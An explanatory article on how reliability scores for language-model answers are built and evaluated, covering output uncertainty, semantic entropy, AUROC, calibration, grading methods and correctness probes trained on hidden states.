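# Correctness probes and output uncertainty in language models

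## How a language model produces an answer, and how a reliability score is judged

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer one small piece at a time, and a wrong answer can read as well as a right one. Researchers have therefore looked for a score for each answer that would help users judge how far to rely on it. The two most common kinds are output uncertainty and correctness probe scores. Output uncertainty measures how widely the model's possible answers vary. A correctness probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal numbers to predict whether the answer is correct.

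### From a question to an answer

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the question "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" to show how a language model works. The software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for each token from that token's previous vector and the vectors of the tokens before it. In the upper layers, the vector for "Species" can carry information about the whole question, including that it asks for an author.

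A hidden state is the vector that the model holds for one token after one layer. Each token has one per layer, and models usually have 12 to 96 layers or more, according to an earlier draft of another chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2025). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), 126 layers, and hidden states of 16,384 numbers each.

To pick the next token, the model takes the last token's hidden state after the last layer and computes from it one score $u_i$, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

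$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j)}$$

These probabilities are the output distribution. For the Darwin question, "Charles" should get a high probability. The software appends "Charles" to the text, the model runs again, and "Darwin" should now get the highest probability. Multiplying the probabilities from each step gives the probability of the whole answer. If "Charles" had a probability of 0.90 and "Darwin" then had 0.99, "Charles Darwin" has a probability of about 0.89. So the term "output distribution" also covers the probabilities of complete answers.

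The software still has to choose a token from the distribution. It can always take the most probable one (greedy decoding), which yields the same answer every time, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). A setting called temperature, written $\tau$, controls how random the draw is. The software divides every logit by $\tau$ before applying softmax. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a four-word vocabulary and logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The top word has a probability of 0.44 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.95 at $\tau = 0.1$. At $\tau = 10$ it has 0.27, and all four words are nearly equally likely. Temperature never changes the order of the words, but it strongly affects how often a repeated question gets a different answer, and therefore any score that counts disagreement among sampled answers.

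### Two candidate scores

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three are wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. But the model wrote them in the day-month format requested, so a wrong answer like "15-06" has the same form as a correct one.

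"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces wrong answers to two stages of training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only by seeing it in the training text. By the paper's analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore maximises the model's expected score, as it would for a student in an exam marked the same way.

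The disagreement among the three birthdays is a clue to their reliability. Output uncertainty measures this kind of variation, either by sampling several answers or by computing a score directly from the token probabilities. It can't detect a confident error, which is a wrong answer with low output uncertainty, such as one the model repeats every time. A correctness probe uses the model's hidden states instead. Researchers train it to tell right answers from wrong ones, using answers whose correctness they have already checked.

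Probes need access to hidden states, which commercial services generally do not provide. Nearly all experiments comparing the two approaches therefore use open models with about 0.1 to 72 billion parameters, and their results may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) calls uncertainty and incorrectness "distinct signals", although one could expect them to be linked, since a model that has learned a fact should both answer consistently and be right. Its evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where models repeat popular falsehoods with little variation. Because these questions invite confident errors, the evidence shows that the two scores can diverge, but not how often they do on ordinary questions.

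### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

The usual yardstick for either score is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, write it as a probability:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(g_i < g_j \mid h_i = 1,\ h_j = 0)$$

Here $g$ is an answer's uncertainty score, and $h$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. For a confidence score, where high means trustworthy, the inequality flips. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

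Suppose a model answers five questions and some method gives each answer a confidence score (the scores here are invented):

| Question | Answer | Mark | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote The Origin of Species? | Charles Darwin | right | 0.95 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney | wrong | 0.90 |
| Which metal has the symbol Fe? | Iron | right | 0.80 |
| In which year did the Berlin Wall fall? | 1989 | right | 0.60 |
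| Who painted The Night Watch? | Vermeer | wrong | 0.30 |

Three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs. "Vermeer" scores below all three right answers, which gives three correctly ordered pairs. "Sydney" scores below only "Charles Darwin", which gives one more. The AUROC is therefore 4/6, or 0.67. In a sample this small, a single confident error lowers the AUROC a lot. If "Sydney" had scored 0.70, the AUROC would have been 5/6, or 0.83.

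Measured AUROCs can be even lower. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tests DeepSeek V4 Flash, a recent model, on 456 synthetic questions that depend on the meaning of a word but omit its definition. Disagreement among ten sampled answers separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62. On the questions that give a common word a new meaning, the model's stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

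### Calibration

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in the table were halved, the AUROC would still be 0.67, although the confidence for "Charles Darwin" would fall to 0.475. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the answers are right, so it depends on the scores' values. If a method gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.9 and 90 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 0.3. The common summary measure is expected calibration error. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) defines it in the usual way, by sorting answers into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size.

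A score can do well on one criterion and badly on the other. Suppose a method gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.9, of which 60 are right, and another 100 answers a confidence of 0.8, of which 20 are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.3 in the first group and 0.6 in the second, so the calibration error is 0.45, which is high. But the group with higher confidence is also right more often, and the AUROC is 0.71. A second method that gives all 200 answers a confidence of 0.4 is perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the 200 are right, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because it gives every answer the same score.

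*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports a case where the score that ranked answers better had the larger calibration error. On one dataset, perplexity, a score computed from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, had an AUROC of 0.71 and a calibration error of 0.74. The plain probability of the whole answer had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.68, and a smaller calibration error, 0.52. Perplexity's large calibration error is less alarming than it looks, because perplexity is not a probability. Someone who wants to sort answers for checking can ignore the calibration error.

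A system that should stay silent when it is likely to be wrong needs more than a good AUROC. It answers only when the score passes a threshold. In the table above, a threshold of 0.85 lets through "Charles Darwin" and "Sydney", so half the answers given are wrong, compared with 40% if the system answered everything. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found a similar failure in Ministral 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on biomedical questions. They tuned the threshold on one set of questions to meet a strict error target, then measured the error rate on another set. When the score measured only output uncertainty, the error rate stayed well above the target.

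Rank correlation (usually Spearman's) measures how similarly two scores order the same answers. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Rank correlation can be computed without knowing which answers are correct. Two scores can have the same AUROC but order the answers differently, so equal AUROCs are weak evidence that they measure the same thing. For Gemma 3 4B on trivia questions, Phillips and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.752 for both a measure of output uncertainty and a correctness probe, but the rank correlation between the two was only 0.34.

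### Who marks the answers

Measuring AUROC or calibration requires marking each answer right or wrong. When there are thousands of answers, researchers automate the marking, usually by comparing each one with a reference answer.

The method that needs less computation is to match strings. ROUGE-L, a popular measure, finds the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order. Its F1 version is twice the length of that sequence divided by the total number of words in both texts. Researchers count an answer as right if its score passes a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5. Suppose the reference is "Charles Darwin". The answer "On the Origin of Species was written by the English naturalist Charles Darwin" has 13 words and shares two with the reference, so it scores 4/15, or 0.27, and fails. "Charles Dickens" shares one word out of two, so it scores 0.5 and passes at a threshold of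 0.3. The other method is to have a second language model judge whether the answer agrees with the reference.

Wrong marks would matter less if they fell at random. Write $a$ for the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $b$ for the share marked wrong that really are wrong. If the marking errors have nothing to do with the score under test, the derivation by Santilli and colleagues simplifies to:

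$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (a + b - 1)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

When $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. Marking errors shrink every AUROC's distance from 0.5 by the same factor, so the better score still has the higher measured AUROC, given enough answers. This is no longer guaranteed when the errors correlate with the score.

Answer length produces this correlation. The probability of a whole answer is a product of numbers below 1, so it tends to fall as the answer gets longer, which makes long answers look uncertain. ROUGE-L F1 also penalises long answers, as the Darwin example shows. The uncertainty score therefore appears to predict errors that are really artefacts of the marking. When Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores on four models and four datasets, changing only the marking method changed how the scores ranked. Using the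 number of tokens in the answer as the score was competitive under most string-based marking but came last when a language model marked the answers.

Santilli and colleagues also had people mark 450 answers, with four people marking each one. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, they report agreement of 80 to 85 between the judge and the human markers, about as high as the agreement among the humans. For ROUGE-L F1 with a threshold of 0.5, agreement with the human markers was 0. This problem affects probes in both training and testing, because both use the marks. A probe trained on ROUGE-L marks had largely learned to detect long answers. Its scores had a rank correlation of −0.7 with answer length, compared with 0.0 for a probe trained on the judge's marks.

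*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) finds the same sensitivity with other scores. For Mistral 7B on a set of real Google queries, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 under ROUGE-L marking and 0.584 under a model judge. Semantic entropy, which measures the spread of sampled answers by meaning, fell from 0.836 to 0.729, so the marking method changed which score ranked higher. With Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, however, both AUROCs rose under the judge.

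Models used as judges also make mistakes. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model judges the answers and helps produce the uncertainty score, its errors can affect both and make the score look more reliable than it is. They advise checking any judge against human grades before using it on a new task.

Answers like "I don't know" are neither right nor wrong in the ordinary sense. *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as errors, while other researchers leave them out. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), a probe beat the entropy of the first token by 0.09 to 0.37 in AUROC on all three models when abstentions were included, and in two of the models the entropy was close to chance or below it. A likely reason is that a model can decline to answer with very little uncertainty about its wording. When the same experiment tested how well the scores separated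 hesitant errors from confident ones, with abstentions excluded, the entropy did better than the probe.

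## What output uncertainty measures

Scores of output uncertainty can differ widely on the same question, partly because some of them count a mere change of wording as uncertainty.

### Scores from one answer

Sequence likelihood is the probability of the whole answer. For a question $x$ and an answer with tokens $s_1, \dots, s_N$, its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p(s \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(s_i \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

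The log-likelihood of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its $N$ tokens. It takes little computation, because it needs only the token probabilities of an answer that the model has already generated. The sum tends to fall as answers get longer, so researchers often divide it by $N$, which is called length normalisation. Perplexity is the exponential of minus that average. If every token has a probability of 0.9, perplexity is 1.11 at any length, while the likelihood is 0.81 for two tokens and 0.12 for twenty. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that normalising amounts to assuming that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. That assumption can fail on trivia questions, where the reference answer is short and a long answer may indicate a problem.

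Token entropy uses the whole distribution over the next token, including the tokens that the model did not choose:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v) \ln p(v)$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The four-word example from Jurafsky and Martin has an entropy of 1.21 nats at a temperature of 1, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four words.

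An answer has one token entropy per step, so researchers have to choose which to use. In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) try the entropy of the first token, the average over the answer, and versions that keep only the most probable tokens. For multiple-choice questions, they add up the probabilities of variants such as "A", "a" and "A)" before computing the entropy over the options. Otherwise, a model that put nearly all its probability on option A but split it among these variants would look uncertain about the answer. This problem is much larger for full sentences, because nobody can list all the ways of writing a correct one.

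### Scores from repeated answers

Another approach is to sample several answers and measure how much they disagree. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, draw five responses at a temperature of 0.7 and use simple rules to extract the final answer from each, such as the last number or the chosen letter. They then compute the entropy of the shares:

$$U = -\sum_{a} \hat{p}(a) \ln \hat{p}(a)$$

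Here $\hat{p}(a)$ is the share of samples that give answer $a$. The method needs only text, so it works on commercial models. On 130 prompts its AUROC ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Formatting tasks probably raised these figures. The AUROC was 0.96 on those tasks, compared with 0.68 on maths problems and 0.66 on multiple-choice questions. For formatting tasks, the rules recorded only whether a response met the instruction, so the samples disagreed exactly when some were right and others wrong.

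Semantic entropy extends the idea to answers in free text. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, refined it. The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues use ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" pass this test as answers to "What is the capital of France?" A separate language model judges entailment in both directions.
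3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group $c$, and take the entropy over the groups:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \ln p(c \mid x)$$

The sampled answers cover only part of the distribution, so Farquhar and colleagues rescale the group probabilities to add up to 1. If token probabilities are unavailable, they use the share of samples in each group instead. This version, discrete semantic entropy, performed about as well in their tests. When answers are single numbers or letters, it is the same calculation that Arana and colleagues use.

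Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect of grouping answers by meaning with a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over wordings is 0.94 nats. Grouping the two Paris answers gives them a combined probability of 0.9 and lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

Grouping also improved the prediction of errors. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy without grouping, across 30 combinations of tasks and open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Those models date from 2023, so the figures are a historical baseline. The score depends on the judge of entailment. In one of their examples, the model answered that a television service began "in 1998" or "on 1 October 1998". The judge put the two answers in separate groups, so consistent answers were scored as uncertain. Because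 sampling and grouping take time, some researchers train semantic entropy probes to predict the score from hidden states.

For numerical answers, variance adds something that entropy lacks. It is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean $\bar{a}$:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} (a_m - \bar{a})^2$$

Entropy treats 1989 and 1990 as simply different, just like 1989 and 1889. Variance takes account of the size of the gap.

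### Four questions with ten answers each

Suppose a model answers each of four questions ten times. The answers here are invented, and the entropies use the share of samples.

| | Question | Ten sampled answers | Entropy over wordings | Entropy over meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Who wrote The Origin of Species? | "Charles Darwin" × 10 (right) | 0 | 0 |
| B | What is the capital of Australia? | "Sydney" × 10 (wrong) | 0 | 0 |
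| C | In which year did the Berlin Wall fall? | "1989" × 4 (right), "1988" × 2, "1990" × 2, "1987" × 1, "1991" × 1 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| D | Which metal has the symbol Fe? | "Iron" × 5, "It's iron" × 5 (all right) | 0.69 | 0 |

Grouping the answers to question D removes the 0.69 nats that came from wording alone. Question B is a confident error, but it gets the same score as question A because the spread of answers is identical. Phillips and colleagues found this in a real model, Qwen3 4B, which gave many right and wrong answers with a semantic entropy of zero.

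On question C, the most common answer is right, but a single sample has only a 40% chance of being right. All ten answers share the score of 1.47 because semantic entropy describes the question rather than a particular answer, but sequence likelihood can differ between "1989" and "1991". Researchers who use semantic entropy therefore have to specify which answer they grade. Farquhar and colleagues grade a separate answer, sampled at a temperature of 0.1.

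The wrong years in C are all close to the right one, so the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is only 1.1 years. If the wrong answers had been 1961 twice, 1945 twice, 1918 and 2001, the entropy would still be 1.47, but the standard deviation would be about 26 years. The original answers are quite useful to someone who needs only the decade.

Ten samples also give a fairly coarse estimate. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.05 and "Sydney" 0.95, there is a 60% chance that all ten samples are "Sydney", so the measured entropy can be zero even when the model has another answer. With five samples the entropy can take only seven values, and Arana and colleagues consider full agreement versus any disagreement the most informative distinction.

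### What makes answers spread out

Spread in a model's answers is most useful for predicting errors when it comes from missing knowledge, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. A lack of skill can also cause spread. When Kalai and colleagues asked the same model how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word has one. The question contains the information needed, but the model receives the word as a few tokens rather than separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing, got the right answer by spelling the word out.

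A model that has all the relevant facts can still give varied answers when a question is ambiguous. The answer to "Who won the World Cup?" depends on the year and the sport. Other questions are clear but have many acceptable answers. Moore and colleagues use a dataset of survey questions, one of which asks for something that might protect you from the sun at the beach. "Umbrella", "sunscreen" and "sun hat" are all acceptable, but they mean different things, so even semantic entropy is high.

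Grouping is meant to remove wording as a cause. The remaining cause, temperature, is a software setting. In the four-word example, the token entropy is 0.19 nats at a temperature of 0.1, 1.21 at 1 and 1.38 at 10, though the model and its input are the same. Entropies measured at different temperatures are therefore not comparable. Temperature also affects how well the score predicts errors. Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at 0.5, because lower temperatures produced too little variety and higher ones produced less accurate answers. They used models from 2022 and marked answers with ROUGE-L, so the exact optimum may differ for other models and marking methods.

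### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Statisticians divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing information, so more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the thing being predicted and would remain even with more data. The standard example is the result of a fair coin toss. Uncertainty from ambiguous questions, or from questions with many acceptable answers, usually counts as aleatoric too, because several answers would remain possible even if the model had every relevant fact.

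A single entropy value doesn't show whether uncertainty comes from missing knowledge or from chance. Suppose a model answers "heads" and "tails" equally often when asked about a future coin toss, and "odd" and "even" equally often when asked whether a certain person was born on an odd or even day of the month. The entropy is 0.69 nats in both cases. A better-informed model could state the birth date, but no amount of training would let it predict the toss.

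The usual formal approach compares many models that could all have come from the same training data. If $p_w$ is the answer distribution of model $w$, the entropy $H$ of the average distribution splits into two parts:

$$H(\text{average of } p_w) = \text{average of } H(p_w) + \text{disagreement between models}$$

The average entropy is the aleatoric part, and the disagreement, which statisticians call mutual information, is the epistemic part. If two models both give heads and tails 0.5 each, the total is 0.69, all of it aleatoric. If one model always answers a birthday question with "3 July" and the other always answers "15 June", the total is again 0.69, but all of it is epistemic. Someone with access to only one of the models would measure 0.69 for the coin and 0 for the birthday. Question B could be like the birthday question, with an answer that another training run would have changed.

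*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) concludes that the semantic entropy of a single model is exactly the aleatoric part. Arana and colleagues use the terms differently and treat disagreement among one model's samples as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. A model that never learned a birthday may spread its probability over many dates, so missing knowledge can show up as entropy within one model. Under the formal split, all such entropy counts as aleatoric, whatever caused it. Farquhar and colleagues avoid the issue by not separating the two kinds of uncertainty.

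Training many large models to measure their disagreement costs too much, so some researchers look for a substitute within a single model. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, use the size of the logits. They treat the $K$ largest logits $a_1, \dots, a_K$ as amounts of evidence and compute

$$\text{epistemic uncertainty} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k}(a_k + 1)}$$

so that large logits mean low uncertainty. There is a reason to doubt this interpretation. Adding 10 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the training loss does not fix the overall level of the logits, but it would lower this score. The authors' own results also call for caution. When they added a false passage to the input, their three models often switched from right answers to wrong ones while this score stayed low.

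### Why uncertainty should predict error

Training links entropy to correctness, which is not part of entropy's definition. A base model, which has had only its initial training on text, learns to reduce the cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

This loss rewards honest probabilities. Suppose that on a certain kind of question the model gives its favourite answer a probability $p$, and that the answer is right in a fraction $q$ of cases. If we count only whether the favourite is right, the expected loss is

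$$L(p) = -q \ln p - (1-q) \ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. With $q = 0.6$, a model that gives its favourite 0.7 has a loss of 0.696, and lowering the probability to 0.6 reduces the loss to 0.673. Training should find such an easy improvement.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from tokens to meanings in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They define semantic confidence as the probability of the most common meaning, which is 1 for questions A, B and D and 0.4 for C. A model is semantically calibrated if its semantic confidence matches how often its most common answer is right. For example, that answer should be right on 70% of the questions where semantic confidence is 0.7. They prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment to its probabilities based on semantic confidence alone would lower the loss.

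The rest of the argument is less certain. It assumes that training leaves no easily learned improvement unused, for which there is only partial proof. The adjustment must also be easy to learn, which is a demanding condition because a model writes one token at a time. To make an answer that means "Paris" less likely overall, the model has to change its probabilities from the first token, so it must be able to estimate from the question alone how likely its answer is to mean "Paris". The theory therefore predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly, but not for models that reason at length before answering.

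Experiments support this. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They took 50 samples per question on two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those below 1 billion parameters. When base models reasoned step by step on maths problems, they became underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common final answer was almost always right but often made up a modest share of the samples. The researchers also trained small add-ons to predict a model's answers from the question alone. The better the add-on predicted the answers, the better calibrated the model was.

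Calibration makes uncertainty useful for ranking. A calibrated model whose confidence varies between questions is right more often where its confidence is higher. But the loss measures how well the model predicts its training text, not whether that text is true. If most texts on a subject repeat the same mistake, a model can lower its loss by repeating it. Kalai and colleagues list errors copied from training text among the causes of false answers, and "Sydney" could be such an error.

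A calibrated model can still make errors about facts missing from its training text, such as an unfamiliar person's birthday, but its uncertainty about those answers will be high.

### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning turns a base model into an assistant that answers requests. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers with the same cross-entropy loss. Later stages reward answers that people prefer or that a checker marks as correct, and these rewards do not favour output probabilities that match each answer's chance of being right. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another 40%. A model that samples them in those proportions is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while one that always gives the likelier answer is right 60% of the time. Rewarding correct answers therefore pushes the model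 towards always giving the likelier answer, even though that answer is wrong 40% of the time.

In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and clearly less so afterwards. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, while a version also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers was much less well calibrated. Many of the instruction-tuned models in their experiments were miscalibrated, typically because they were overconfident.

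Moore and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of open models, 30 models in all, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They used uncertainty measures computed from token probabilities. Tuning made calibration worse on many of these measures for multiple-choice questions, but improved it on some for open-ended questions. The damage evidently depends on the task and the measure, and these results are weak evidence about much larger models.

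Tuning may also make models more sensitive to how a question is phrased. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) tested the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on the same questions in different words, and the chat version's answers depended more on the phrasing. Sampling ten answers to one phrasing would miss this variation.

Reinforcement learning on maths and reasoning problems, now a standard part of training, usually just rewards correct answers. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) cites evidence that this worsens calibration, and proposes an extra reward for right answers that agree with the model's other samples and for wrong answers that disagree with them. Ten identical wrong answers, as in question B, would get none of this extra reward.

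Output uncertainty can be useful even when it is poorly calibrated. Instruction tuning can raise a model's confidence in all its answers while largely preserving their ranking by confidence, and AUROC depends only on that ranking. The AUROC of 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues report comes entirely from instruction-tuned models.

### Asking the model

A different approach is to ask the model about its answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced P(True). The model first proposes an answer, and a second prompt then asks whether that answer is true. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "true":

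$$P(\text{True}) = p(\text{"true"} \mid \text{question, proposed answer, request to judge it})$$

P(True) needs token probabilities and one more run of the model. In principle it can separate questions A and B, because a model that always answers "Sydney" could still give "true" a low probability when asked to check that answer. The 2022 paper found that self-evaluation worked better when the model first saw several of its own samples. Farquhar and colleagues gave their models such samples and up to 20 worked examples with the correct verdicts. In their tests, P(True) reached an average AUROC of 0.698, well below semantic entropy, but it seemed to improve with model size. Their largest model had 70 billion parameters and is now three years old, so the ranking could be different today.

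Stated confidence is simpler still, because the user needs only the text. The model writes how sure it is, either as a number ("90% sure") or in words ("probably"). But this statement is also generated text and can vary from one sample to the next. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* found that answers with the same meaning came with different stated confidences. Even for a recent model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, stated confidence did slightly worse than chance on familiar words with new meanings.

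Both methods rely on the model's output. The Anthropic researchers also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. Like training a correctness probe, this requires answers already marked right or wrong.

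## What a correctness probe measures

What a correctness probe learns to predict depends on what its training labels mean, and papers on "truthfulness" in language models use labels with quite different meanings.

### Building a probe

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes probing with two functions. The language model $f$ turns an input $x$ into an output and produces a hidden state $f_l(x)$ at each layer $l$. The probe $g$ predicts some property $z$ from that hidden state. In early work, the property was usually linguistic, such as a word's part of speech. For a correctness probe, it is whether an answer is right. Training the probe does not change the language model.

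Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, follow a typical procedure:

1. Collect questions with known answers. They used ten datasets, most with 10,000 questions for training and 10,000 for testing.
2. Let the model answer. They used greedy decoding and did not restrict the form of the answer, so a response could be a full sentence such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...".
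3. Mark the answers. On most datasets, a response counted as right if it contained the reference answer before any wrong alternative. They left out refusals.
4. Store the hidden state for one token at one layer.
5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the mark from the hidden state.
6. Compute the AUROC on the test questions.

The resulting probe is specific to one model, because a different model would get different questions right and have different hidden states.

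Logistic regression turns a hidden state $h$ into a probability:

$$P(\text{right} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(w \cdot h + b))}$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each number in the hidden state, and $b$ is a constant. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and fitting gave $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$. A hidden state of (1.2, 0.4) would give a score of $w \cdot h + b = 1.5$ and a probability of 0.82, while (0.3, 0.9) would give a score of −0.8 and a probability of 0.31. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction, and the score depends on how far the hidden state lies along it.

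Fitting minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the marks, plus a penalty on large weights:

$$-\sum_i \left[ z_i \ln p_i + (1 - z_i) \ln(1 - p_i) \right] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $z_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $p_i$ is the probe's probability for that answer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty and the separate test questions both guard against memorisation. With hidden states of 16,384 numbers, as in Llama 3.1 405B, a linear classifier can generally separate 10,000 training answers perfectly even if someone assigned the marks by tossing a coin. A perfect AUROC on the training questions would therefore mean nothing.

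Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use a simpler probe. They average the hidden states for right answers to get $\mu_{\text{right}}$, do the same for wrong answers, and take the difference as the direction:

$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu) \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. The score ranks answers but is not a probability. This probe needs little data. About 160 marked questions gave fairly stable results, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of 48,540. The expensive part is running the language model to collect answers and hidden states, which took about 160 hours on graphics processors. Training the probe took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor.

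### Choosing the layer and the token

A 20-token response from a 32-layer model has 640 hidden states to probe, and the question has more. Orgad and colleagues trained probes at every layer, on tokens from the last one in the question to the end of the response. Middle and later layers usually worked best. The AUROC was fairly high at the end of the question, fell as the response began, and peaked at the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in the example above.

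The table gives some of their AUROCs for two instruction-tuned models on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and on a set of maths problems. The lower rows show output-based scores computed at the same answer tokens.

| Score | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, last token of question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
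| Probe, last token of response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe, last token of exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Lowest logit in exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| P(True) for exact answer | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

The choice of token can decide which method looks better. For Llama 3 8B on trivia, a probe at the end of the question does slightly worse than the lowest logit, while the best probe has an AUROC 0.04 higher than the lowest logit. The best probe's lead grows to 0.17 when it is compared with the average logit over the whole response, which has an AUROC of 0.66. These comparisons leave out semantic entropy.

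Using the exact answer requires first finding it in the response. When simple matching failed, Orgad and colleagues had a language model extract it, and they dropped questions where no valid extraction was possible. Their figures therefore apply to responses that contain a short, identifiable answer.

They set aside a fifth of the training data to choose the layer. Choosing it on the test questions would inflate the result, because the highest of many noisy AUROCs is partly high by luck. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues likewise used 10,000 separate questions to choose theirs. The best layer was number 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and number 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Many other layers would have done nearly as well, because in every model the AUROC rose through the early layers and levelled off around the middle.

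### Three targets

Some probes predict whether a supplied statement is true. The experimenter writes sentences such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra", labels them true or false, and records the model's hidden states as it processes them. Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023) and Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) both use such statements. Marks and Tegmark conclude that sufficiently large models represent the truth of these statements linearly, meaning that a single direction in the hidden states separates true from false. The labels depend only on the facts, so they are the same for every model.

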